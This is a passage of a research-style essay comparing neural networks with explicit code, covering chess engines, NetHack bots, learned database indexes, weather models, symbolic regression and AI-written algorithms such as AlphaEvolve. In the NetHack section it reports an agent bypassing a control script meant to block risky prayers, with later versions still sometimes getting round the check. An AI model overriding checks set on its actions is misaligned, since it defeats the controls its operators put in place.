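These times are estimates from chip-design software, and neither team ran its formulas in a working trigger. For jets, the fairer comparison reduces the speedup from 13 times to 5.5 times, although the formula also uses about 43 times fewer of the chip's logic cells. For handwritten digits, the speedup is larger, but both the formula and the compressed network have lost too much accuracy to be much use for tasks such as reading postcodes. The digit formulas also combine the brightness of dozens of pixels in ways that nobody could explain. They are very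 sparse networks written as algebra, and they run fast because they are small, not because the search discovered the features that distinguish one digit from another.

In both cosmology and particle physics, a formula was between 5 and 36 times faster than a network for the same single task. For addition in a large language model, the factor is millions because the model is far bigger than the task requires. The original jet network has about 4,000 weights and needs about 8,500 operations, while a language model with 100 billion active parameters uses over 20 million times as many operations for a single token. If such a model had learned to classify jets, distilling that skill into the small network would provide nearly all of the saving, and a formula would add only a further factor of 5 or 10.

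### More variables and more noise

The number of possible formulas rises steeply with the number of variables. If a formula joins ten variables, with repeats allowed, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, there are about 10^15 possible formulas with four variables to choose from, about 10^29 with 100, and about 10^48 with the 8,000 numbers that may represent one token in a language model. A good search tries only a tiny fraction of these, but finding the best formula is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. Tsoi and colleagues note that researchers had tested most methods on fewer than about ten inputs.

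The standard test, SRBench, has 252 datasets, according to *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation* (2024). The true equation is known for 130 of them, and most of those equations come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports a nearly perfect fit on 97.0 per cent of the 130 problems when the data are exact, 96.3 per cent when the data have random errors of about 1 per cent, and 70.1 per cent when the errors are about 10 per cent. On 14 problems about systems that change over time, the figure falls from 90 to 17 per cent. The formulas that fit the exact data are also long, with a median of 216 constants before they are simplified.

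Noise should matter less for conversion than for science, because a network always gives the same output for the same input and an AI could query its own network as often as it needed. The network's mistakes still act like noise if the aim is to find the rule behind its behaviour. The number of variables is a more serious limit. Good scores on textbook equations also don't guarantee success elsewhere. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a comparison in which most of the 12 methods tested performed poorly on 28 datasets from cosmology and particle astrophysics. Bartlett and colleagues may have done well partly because they knew the physics and chose their formula by eye from a long list.

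### Language models that propose formulas

A language model can replace random mutation with educated guesses. In LLM-SR, the model reads a description of the problem and some earlier attempts, then writes new candidates, and ordinary code fits the constants and scores the results. Testing this fairly is difficult because language models have read Feynman's equations and may recite them. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore contains 239 new problems, of which 111 are known equations rearranged into unfamiliar forms and 128 are known equations with invented terms added. The best systems found the right form for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged equations and 28.1 per cent of those with invented terms.

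Results from 2026 depend heavily on what counts as success. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports better accuracy than earlier methods in every part of the benchmark, using language models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters. *RISR* (2026) gives two sets of results for LLM-SR. In the better set, 41 per cent of the formulas for the invented equations matched the data to within 1 per cent, but only 18 per cent matched to within 0.1 per cent. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether formulas had the right form, and every method it compared scored below 10 per cent. However, a formula with the wrong form is good enough for saving computation if its predictions are accurate over the range that matters.

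Conventional search remains hard to beat. *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* (2026) found that, by a looser standard, genetic programming recovered 96 per cent of a set of invented equations and a language model alone recovered 71 per cent. The language model recovered only 12 per cent of rearranged equations, but combining the two methods succeeded on 25 of the 46 problems on which genetic programming had failed badly. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) found that a language model did best when it only steered a conventional search program. With steering, 95.8 per cent of predictions on Feynman's equations were within 10 per cent of the true value, compared with 92.2 per cent for the search program alone and 89.2 per cent when the language model wrote the formulas itself. Steering also used about 24 times fewer tokens than having the language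 model write the formulas.

Many of these experiments used small or old language models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. The strongest models of December 2026 would probably score much higher. Their better guesses can shorten the search, but they can't produce a short formula for a skill that doesn't have one.

### From physics to reading and planning

The successful formulas have few inputs. The power spectrum correction by Bartlett and colleagues uses four, and the jet formulas use at most 16. The underlying laws are also mostly smooth, meaning that a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. A formula that is nearly right therefore scores nearly as well as the right one, so the scores can guide the search. The researchers also knew a good deal about the structure in advance, either from Newton's laws or from an existing formula that needed only a correction.

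Reading has none of these advantages. A 20-token message enters a large language model as about 160,000 numbers. Changing "now" to "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a formula that is nearly right may give the opposite of the right answer. Linguists know a lot about grammar, but they have no formula for meaning that is accurate to a few per cent. The closest experiments used images, which also have many inputs and no known law, and the formulas lost accuracy without explaining anything.

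Planning is a more mixed case. Some of it is estimation from a few numbers, such as how long a journey will take or whether a budget will last, and short formulas handle that well. People have already written most of these formulas, so an AI could use them without examining its own network. A short formula might also compare plans if the model first reduced each one to a handful of numbers, as the graph network does with its messages, but ordinary language models have no such bottleneck. Even if one did, the network would still have to compute those numbers from the situation, so the overall saving could be small.

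## Contests between learned networks and hand-written algorithms

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who built both the network and the program that replaced it, and the network was often larger than the task required. In a few fields, different groups have spent years improving hand-written code and learned networks for the same task, so neither is a weak baseline. Chess is the best documented of these fields.

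### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

A chess program, or engine, has two main parts. The search plays through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008, uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move. Until 2020 its evaluation was also ordinary code. It added up points for features such as pawn structure and king safety, and the developers tested changes to it in thousands of automatic games.

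Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced that on 6 August 2020 the chess engine's developers added a small neural network that could do the same job as its hand-written evaluation. The network had learned from millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching some moves ahead, so it can give, without searching, part of what the old evaluation needed a search to find.

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". The first version had about 10.5 million weights, nearly all of them in one table. The table has a row of 256 numbers for each combination of the king's square, another piece and that piece's square. The engine adds up the rows for the pieces on the board. A typical move changes only two or three rows, so the engine updates the previous total by subtracting the old rows and adding the new ones. The remaining layers have about 17,000 weights. An evaluation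 therefore usually uses fewer than 20,000 of the 10.5 million weights, much as Engram reads only a few rows of its table for each token.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 per cent. In 60,000 fast games against the version with the old evaluation, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 points. In 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads, its lead was 89 points.

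The network made Stockfish slower. Lichess, a chess website that runs Stockfish for its users, found that 2.25 million positions with the network took as long as 4 million with the old evaluation, so each position took about 1.8 times as long. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the network halved the engine's speed. But both versions had the same amount of time to play, so the gain of about 90 Elo points already accounts for the slowdown.

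Computer Chess Index (2026) rates every version on the same type of processor. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, rated 90 to 168 points higher than Stockfish 11, depending on the time allowed. Stockfish had gained 104 to 131 points between versions 8 and 11, which took over three years.

The old evaluation stayed in the program for five releases, but by the end the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, it made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and deleting it weakened the engine by about 2 points. Version 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it, and the developers gave the lopsided positions to a second, smaller network. In version 19, the current one, they removed that network too, because it was weak in some of these positions.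 They measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18 from all the changes in that release.

Replacing Stockfish's first network with the best code people had written would have made the engine about 1.8 times faster per position but about 90 points weaker at equal time. Better code may exist, but no replacement could have saved much more time, because the network already ran quickly and the engine also needs time for search.

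### Large networks that play without search

The search that calls Stockfish's network is still explicit code. On the fastest hardware, version 18 examines over 500 million positions per second, according to the Stockfish team. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of this search a network could replace. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's scores. Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to produce the 15 billion training examples. The transformer scores each legal move with one forward pass and plays the highest-scoring one, without looking further ahead.

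The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, it reached only 2,299, while Stockfish 16 reached 2,935 with 1.5 seconds per move. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's search, but that a perfect copy is not yet possible.

Better network design has since made this kind of play possible with much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to the way pieces move. The table gives the paper's estimates, with the network by Ruoss and colleagues fixed at its earlier rating.

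| Network without search | Operations per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 427 billion | 2,299 |
| Older Leela network, scoring every legal move | 249 billion | 2,168 |
| Chessformer, scoring every legal move | 152 billion | 2,466 |
| Chessformer, one forward pass | 7.6 billion | 2,374 |

With one forward pass, Chessformer plays better than the 2024 network and uses 56 times less computation, although no part of it has been rewritten as code. A comparison that used only the 2024 network would have greatly overstated how much computation rewriting a network as code could save.

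Search still adds far more strength than a better network does. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network with 6.3 million parameters that plays at a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Here the search code improves play by making good use of much more computation, not by saving any.

The other leading engine, Leela Chess Zero, is also a hybrid, but it has a much larger network and examines far fewer positions than Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a standard rating list that had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 on 19 April 2026. Leela has beaten Stockfish in several tournaments since adopting the Chessformer design, which added over 100 rating points in tests by Monroe and colleagues.

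### Modern engines on old computers

Running a new engine at the speed of an old computer separates progress in software from progress in hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* did this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with no neural network, by limiting the number of positions it could examine and using old benchmarks to match each limit to a computer. Stockfish 8 reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion in the 1990s, at the speed of a 486 desktop processor from 1994. IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, to beat him in 1997. The paper estimates that better software gave a gain of two to three orders of magnitude. Nobody ran the engine on a real 486, which would have had much less memory, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

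The reverse experiment gives an old engine more computing time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Software improvements halved the computation needed for a given strength about every 1.6 years. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The games were very short, so the result might differ for long ones.

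In that experiment, eight times as much computation raised Stockfish 3 by 189 Elo points, or 63 per doubling. At that rate, the hand-written version would have needed about 2.7 times as much computing time to gain the 90 points that the network added in 2020, so in this case the network was the more efficient form of the skill.

A more recent test shows how little computation the combination of search and network needs. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reprints an account of an experiment by a chess enthusiast called EvilNalu, who ran Stockfish 17.1 on a slowed-down Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with a fifteenth of its opponent's time. This was equivalent to examining about 100 positions per second in a normal tournament game. The opponent was the first version of Stockfish, running on a modern processor. EvilNalu had rated this opponent at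 about 2,850 by playing it against a program that drew with the world champion in 2002. Stockfish 17.1 won 43 games, drew 33 and lost 24, which gives it a rating of about 2,900. EvilNalu estimates that a 386, a processor from the 1980s, could examine 350 positions per second, although the network would not fit in its memory.

In EvilNalu's test, Stockfish examined about 16,000 positions per move in a game of 60 moves. Its network uses about 110,000 simple operations per position, so each move took roughly 2 billion. The 270-million-parameter network uses 427 billion per move to play at about the same nominal rating, which may overstate its strength because Lichess ratings tend to be higher than tournament ones. A short search program with a small network can therefore play at that level with at least 200 times less computation than a large network alone. Conversion to code could bring a similar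 gain where a network has had to learn a search. But a better network can also achieve most of that reduction, as Chessformer shows with a single pass.

### NetHack

NetHack, a computer game from 1987, suits hand-written code better. The player descends through more than 50 randomly generated dungeon levels to fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. A game can last tens of thousands of moves, and death is permanent. A 2021 contest was open to both trained networks and hand-written bots. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written bots took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. That entry, RAPH, used a trained network for fighting and code for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and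 Fergus, 2023) reports a larger gap, with the bots scoring more than four times as high as neural methods.

AutoAscend consists of routines that can interrupt each other. For example, the bot stops exploring when a monster comes into view and stops fighting when it urgently needs to heal. Its programmers could also copy rules from players' guides, such as how long to wait between prayers. A network has to learn such rules by trial and error, and in NetHack the reward for a good decision may come thousands of moves later.

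Both teams thought combat was the hardest part of the game to write as code. AutoAscend chose its moves by giving points to 34 possible actions, and its team thought a trained model could do this much better. RAPH already used one for this. The contest shows that code did better than the networks of 2021, but not that it could play the game well, since even AutoAscend scored only just above a beginner.

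Piterbarg and colleagues then tried to train a network to imitate the AutoAscend bot, using a large set of recordings of its play. Their best network beat the median scores of earlier networks by 127 per cent when it learned only from recordings, and by 25 per cent when it could also practise in the game. Making the network bigger was not enough to catch up with the bot. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports that learned agents were still improving after 30 billion training samples.

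Since then, researchers have turned to language models. They often measure progression, which estimates from how far the player has got how likely a human in the same position would be to win. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best game on a public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6 per cent. Their own system, with GPT-5.6, reached 25.7 per cent in a single game. It saves every observation in a log, which the model searches by writing code. When the model played five games in a row and could consult the log of earlier ones, its best game averaged 24.5 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent without the log.

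It is unclear whether these systems have overtaken AutoAscend, because the 2021 contest used the game's own score instead of progression. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the leaderboard's undated documentation, still lists a hand-coded bot as the best agent. A bot also needs almost no compute, while a language model may have to process a long description of the dungeon hundreds of times in a game.

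In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this overhead code can remove. They wrote 78 skills in Python, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, and tested 14 language models in three setups, where the models could choose only single keystrokes, only whole skills, or either.

| The model chooses | Progression | Tokens per game | Cost per game |
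|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 0.69% | 6.72 million | $4.35 |
| Keystrokes or skills | 1.88% | 3.54 million | $1.36 |
| Skills | 1.98% | 1.74 million | $0.59 |

With skills alone, the models got almost three times as far and used 3.9 times fewer tokens. The cost fell by a factor of 7.4, but a few expensive models probably dominate that average. If running the code takes almost no compute, the 3.9-fold reduction in tokens corresponds to a coverage, f, of about 74 per cent. This is one of the few direct measurements of coverage in a long and varied task, but it is rough because the games also lasted for different numbers of moves.

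Allowing keystrokes as a fallback reduced the token saving to a factor of 1.9 but made the system more robust. In one game, a vault guard told the player to drop some gold, which no skill covered. The model tried several skills without success, then dropped the gold by keystroke, walked out and went back to exploring with code. When Cupiał and colleagues removed whole groups of skills, performance generally fell less for models that could still use keystrokes.

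People wrote those skills, but current models can write their own. Correct code still helps only if the network uses it. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 plays with a control script that refuses to pray when prayer is likely to fail. In an early game, the model bypassed the script, prayed by keystroke and died with a score of 576. It then added a rule to its notes to pray only through the script. In a later game, it waited until the script allowed a prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. These are two chosen examples, and later versions of the agent still sometimes bypassed the check and died.

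### Database indexes and caches

In systems software, a decision often has to take less than a microsecond, so the time a network takes to run matters more than it does in games. A database index, for example, finds the position of a record. The usual kind is the B-tree, which narrows the position down through a series of comparisons. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018), Tim Kraska and colleagues pointed out that an index is a function from a key to a position, which a model could learn.

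Kraska and colleagues first tried a network with two layers of 32 units on 200 million web-server records. It took about 80,000 nanoseconds to run, while a B-tree took about 300. Most of the delay came from TensorFlow, a software library designed for large networks. They then generated C++ code from their trained models, which let simple ones run in about 30 nanoseconds. They also divided the keys among thousands of tiny models, many of them straight lines that take one multiplication and one addition to compute. Each model predicts roughly where the record is, and an ordinary search of the nearby positions finds it exactly. The resulting index was up to 70 per cent faster than a B-tree and took up about a tenth of the memory. A later benchmark by Ryan Marcus and colleagues confirmed that learned indexes can be faster, at least when the data stay in memory and don't change.

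The learned index beat the B-tree only when it was so simple that it was hardly a network any more. It is still a success for learning, because the slopes of the lines come from the data and a programmer could not have written them in advance.

A cache holds copies of data that users are likely to request again, and a full cache has to discard something for each new item. The classic rule discards the item that has gone unused for longest. Learning Relaxed Belady, a method from 2020, predicts when someone will next request each item. It uses decision trees, which need less computation than most networks, and in simulations it reduced traffic by 4 to 25 per cent compared with a typical cache. Making a prediction for every item still takes a lot of computation, so GL-Cache, from 2023, makes one prediction for a whole group of items. On average it handled 228 times as many requests per second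 as Learning Relaxed Belady, with a 7 per cent higher hit rate.

In the same year, some of the researchers behind GL-Cache published S3-FIFO, a short hand-written rule. By studying the data, they had found that most items in a typical cache are not needed twice within a short time. S3-FIFO therefore puts new items in a small queue and quickly discards those that nobody requests again, which takes only a few instructions per request. In tests on records of real traffic from 14 sources, it had the lowest average miss rate on ten of them.

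A large language model is far too slow to run for every request, but it can write a rule in advance. *Vulcan* (2025) reports that an agent based on Claude Code found fast rules in ten attempts at changing a cache simulator, but did not reliably produce safe code. *Vulcan* therefore lets the model write only the code that makes the decision, not the rest of the system.

### Neural weather forecasts

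In weather forecasting, a network has replaced explicit code and needs much less computation. Traditional forecasts divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each box in short time steps. Many meteorologists consider the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) the best of this kind. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network with about 37 million parameters trained on 39 years of past weather. It was more accurate than ECMWF's model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the physics model takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

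Most of this saving comes from calculating the weather at fewer places and less often. ECMWF's model updates about 6.6 million columns of air, each with 137 levels, every seven and a half minutes. GraphCast updates about one million columns, each with 37 levels, every six hours, so over a ten-day forecast it calculates about 1,100 times fewer points. A physics program cannot simply take six-hour steps, because its equations describe how the air changes from one moment to the next. GraphCast learned to predict six hours ahead in one step, and nobody knows how to write that method as equations.

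In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own neural weather model alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF estimates that the neural model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. If an AI converted such a network into readable code by recovering the physics behind it, the code could be about 1,000 times slower than the network.

The networks still depend on the older code. They learn from a reconstruction of past weather that a physics model helped to produce, and they usually start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that comes from the same kind of model. A 2025 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model remained better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, for which the networks had no examples. Google's NeuralGCM combines the two, using code to solve the equations for large-scale air movements and a network to handle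 processes such as clouds that are too small for the grid.

Claims of this kind need checking, because many teams compare their networks with weak competing methods. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers in which machine learning had beaten a standard method for solving equations about fluids, and found that 60 of them (79 per cent) had used a weak baseline. A fair test compares the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and uses an efficient standard method. Otherwise, a network accurate to within 1 per cent may look 1,000 times faster than a solver set to be accurate to within a millionth, even though the same solver would also have been fast on a coarser grid.

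The weather results are more convincing than most. GraphCast's forecasts were more accurate than those of the best physics model in use. But the physics model works on a grid about three times finer in each direction. On GraphCast's grid, it would have about six times fewer columns and could take time steps about three times longer, so it would need nearly 20 times less computation, though it would also be less accurate. Some of the thousandfold saving therefore comes from GraphCast's coarser grid.

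Weak baselines can also exaggerate the gain from converting a network into code, as the particle-physics experiments with jets showed.

### When each form is faster

Explicit code wins when somebody knows an exact procedure that takes few steps. A program can track a NetHack inventory or a tree of chess moves perfectly with almost no computation, while a network has to learn to do it and may still make mistakes. Code also wins when even a small network is too slow for the decision, as with S3-FIFO.

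A network is faster than hand-written code when the known procedure is long and an approximate answer is good enough. GraphCast skips thousands of small time steps, and Stockfish's network replaces some of the search that the old evaluation would have needed. In both cases the long procedure already existed as explicit code, and the network used less compute because it did a different calculation.

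However, an explicit formula can sometimes replace the network and run faster. In cosmology, a neural emulator was faster than the physics code, and the formula by Bartlett and colleagues was faster still. A short formula worked there because the answer depends on only four quantities. One is much less likely to exist for weather forecasting, which depends on millions of quantities, or for evaluating a chess position, which depends on where every piece stands.

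The best systems are often hybrids because code can make an approximate network reliable. A learned index may be wrong by 50 places, but a short search corrects it. A network that misjudges one chess position does little harm if the search also covers the positions that follow. Code can also direct a network's computation to where it is most useful, as alpha-beta search does when it skips hopeless moves.

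There is less to gain from converting these hybrids to code. Stockfish's search has been code from the start, and its network evaluates positions better than people's best code did. A language model that plans by writing out thousands of tokens could gain more, because it still relies on a slow, learned search.

### The bitter lesson when an AI writes the code

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. *Measuring hardware overhang* takes him to mean that more computation brings gains of orders of magnitude, while clever algorithms bring a factor of two or less. On that reading, the chess experiments contradict him, because better software was worth a factor of 32 in eight years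 and better hardware a factor of eight.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two methods that make good use of computation. A chess search is a fairly short program, so the essay is not an argument for networks over code. Stockfish fits his account well, because it kept its search, which could use more computation, and dropped the code that contained people's knowledge of chess.

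One of his reasons for this pattern is that human effort doesn't grow with computing power. Adding knowledge by hand helps for a while, but then progress slows. This reason is much weaker when an AI writes the code, because more computation then produces more programming. *Learning Beyond Gradients* similarly argues that large collections of hand-written rules become too much work for people to keep up to date, but that coding agents can test, correct and extend them continuously.

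Sutton's other reason applies to AI programmers as well as human ones. He thinks the contents of minds are so complex that we shouldn't expect to find a simple way to write them down. If judging a chess position depends on thousands of small influences, a program written by an AI would need to include them too, and would end up resembling the network. Stockfish's history gives this some support. Monroe and colleagues note that the project uses thousands of processor cores to test over 10,000 possible improvements a year, so its code has been tested with far more computation than most hand-written software. The network still overtook the old hand-written evaluation within months.

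A recent robotics experiment shows how general learning and explicit code can work together. Anthropic had people and models make a four-legged robot do tasks such as fetching a ball, mostly by writing programs to control it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all in August 2025, and that people who had its help took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes. The newsletter presents this as the bitter lesson in robotics, because a general model improved through scale and not through special training on robots. But the larger model's advantage was largely in writing code.

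Chess would allow a more direct test. Current coding agents could try to write an evaluation function without a neural network, using as much computation for testing as they need, and play it against Stockfish 19 at equal time. If their code won, that would be good evidence that the old hand-written evaluation lost because people could not write enough of it. If their code lost badly, the skill probably has no explicit form that needs less computation than the network.

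## Algorithms written by AI systems

A coding agent could search for a better chess evaluation without needing to read the weights of Stockfish's network or its own. It could write a program, test it, and use the result to write a better one. Google already runs code that an AI system found this way. Researchers have also compared such programs with language models that do the same planning and game-playing tasks directly.

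### Writing, testing and selecting

Google DeepMind published an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. Both work in a loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the task, a simple program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt. A language model then writes changes to them.
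3. The system runs the new programs and the evaluator scores them.
4. The system discards the programs that fail, stores the best ones, and goes back to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. As in genetic programming, near-copies of one early success can take over the population. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve prevents this by evolving separate groups of programs independently, or by considering a program's length and complexity as well as its score.

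FunSearch found a better rule for a packing problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must immediately put each into a bin, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. On sets of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more. The new rule puts an item in a nearly full bin only if the item would leave almost no space. Otherwise it chooses a roomier bin, which avoids leaving gaps too small for any later item. The rule is a few lines of Python, but people had worked on the problem for decades without finding it.

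FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands. It can also change whole programs, whereas FunSearch changed one short function. Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

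A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, which leaves those processors unusable. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that helps Google's scheduler decide which machine should get each job, based on the processing power and memory the job needs and how much of each the machine has free. Google reports that the function recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources.

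Google's engineers had also considered a network trained by reinforcement learning for this decision. They chose the AI-written code because it performed better, and because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. This was a direct comparison between AI-written code and a learned policy, but it is weak evidence about skills such as reading, because the decision depends on only a few numbers, as the formulas in cosmology did.

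AlphaEvolve also worked on the low-level code that trains Gemini, Google's language model. A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles that fit in its fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, which made the multiplication routine 23 per cent faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken only about 5 per cent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention by 32 per cent. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's other uses.

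These are small gains on software that expert engineers had already tuned for years. AI has achieved larger gains on software that had not been tuned this way. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 open-source models for predicting and designing biological molecules by a factor of about four on average, in just under four weeks. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos 5.1 had made seven such models up to 2.5 times faster. Most of these models probably came from research groups that had little time to make them faster.

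None of this work on kernels and biological models converts a learned skill into code, because the same networks still perform the tasks. The scheduling function does not either, because it replaced older code. Planning is a better example of code taking over a model's own judgement.

### Planning with code

In classical planning, a program receives a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, such as delivering a set of parcels with two lorries. It searches through sequences of actions, using a function called a heuristic to estimate how far each situation is from the goal. A good heuristic lets the program ignore most of the possible sequences.

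In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp had language models write several heuristics in Python for each type of planning problem, then kept the one that did best on small training problems. An ordinary search program using the chosen heuristics solved substantially more new problems than language models did by writing out plans themselves. Every plan it found was correct, because the search tries only legal actions. The heuristics did about as well as the best ones other researchers had obtained by machine learning, even though the search program was written in Python, which runs more slowly than the C++ used for the competing programs.

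Models have since become better at planning directly. Later in 2025 the same three researchers found that GPT-5, writing out its own plans, solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Code may therefore no longer be much more accurate, but it still takes much less compute when there are many problems of the same type. Suppose a model uses 250,000 tokens to write and test a heuristic, and 20,000 tokens to write one plan. Code then uses fewer tokens in total if there are 13 or more problems, and each further problem needs no forward passes.

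In these experiments, a few lines of Python supply the estimates that guide the search in planning. The commenter on the 2023 post had accepted that code could take over the search procedure, but expected the estimates to still take a lot of computation. The experiments are only limited evidence against that view, because somebody had already described each problem in a formal language. Planning a wedding also involves working out what the relevant facts are, which a heuristic can't do.

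In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game and some sample play, and it wrote a Python program that simulated the game. The program served as a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each possible action so that an agent can try out plans before it acts. A standard search program then used the simulation to choose moves. This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented so that no model could have seen them before.

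*AutoHarness* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, removed the language model from play altogether. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, wrote a complete program for playing each of 16 single-player text games. On average, these programs scored higher than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 did when they played the games themselves.

### A theme park simulated in code

*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) builds world models for a simulated theme park business, which involves chance as well as fixed rules. An agent builds rides, runs shops and hires staff while trying not to go bankrupt. GPT-4.1 mini writes Python code for everything that follows fixed rules, such as paying for a new ride, and small neural networks predict the uncertain quantities, such as income. The language model also suggests which of these quantities affect which others, and a search program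 tests its suggestions against recorded games.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared CASSANDRA with WALL-E, a system in which a language model predicts each next state of the park. They also tested two weaker versions of CASSANDRA that used the same code but arranged the small networks differently. All four systems had about an hour to plan each action.

| World model | Seconds per prediction | Parks that lasted 50 days |
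|---|---|---|
| WALL-E, language model predicts | 222.3 | 27% |
| CASSANDRA, each uncertain quantity predicted separately | 8.4 | 29% |
| CASSANDRA, quantities linked in random order | 9.6 | 47% |
| CASSANDRA, full version | 10.7 | 95% |

The full version of CASSANDRA makes predictions 21 times faster than WALL-E. A planner that makes one prediction after another can make about 340 in an hour with CASSANDRA and 16 with WALL-E. CASSANDRA's better results came mostly from linking the uncertain quantities correctly, not from speed. The version that predicted each quantity separately was even faster, but hardly any more of its parks survived than WALL-E's. Small networks, not code, predict the uncertain quantities.

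The code was more accurate than the language model in only some respects. It never put a fixed quantity in the wrong category, while the language model did so 5.6 per cent of the time. But on fixed quantities that are numbers, the language model's typical error was about half as large. Code can only include rules that its author has worked out. The park's documentation doesn't give the formula for how much less exciting duplicate rides become, and a competing system that also wrote code with GPT-4.1 mini never found it, though a stronger model might have.

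A saving factor of 21 is also low for replacing a language model with code. The competing system used only code and predicted only the fixed quantities, but it took 3.4 seconds per prediction, which is very slow for a program that updates a list of facts about a park. Better programming could probably make the factor much larger.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Someone who wants to convert a skill into code without reading the network's weights can still run the network on any input and observe the output. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisations METR and Epoch AI, gives AI agents a similar task with ordinary software. The agent can run a program and see some test cases, but can't see the source code, and must write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 453*). The benchmark has more than 20 target programs, including compression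 tools and interpreters for programming languages.

Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. METR and Epoch AI guess that this would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks without AI. On larger programs, the agents kept making progress as they used more tokens. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the current limit is probably higher. Clark notes that some of the success may come from memory, because a model may have seen the simpler programs during training.

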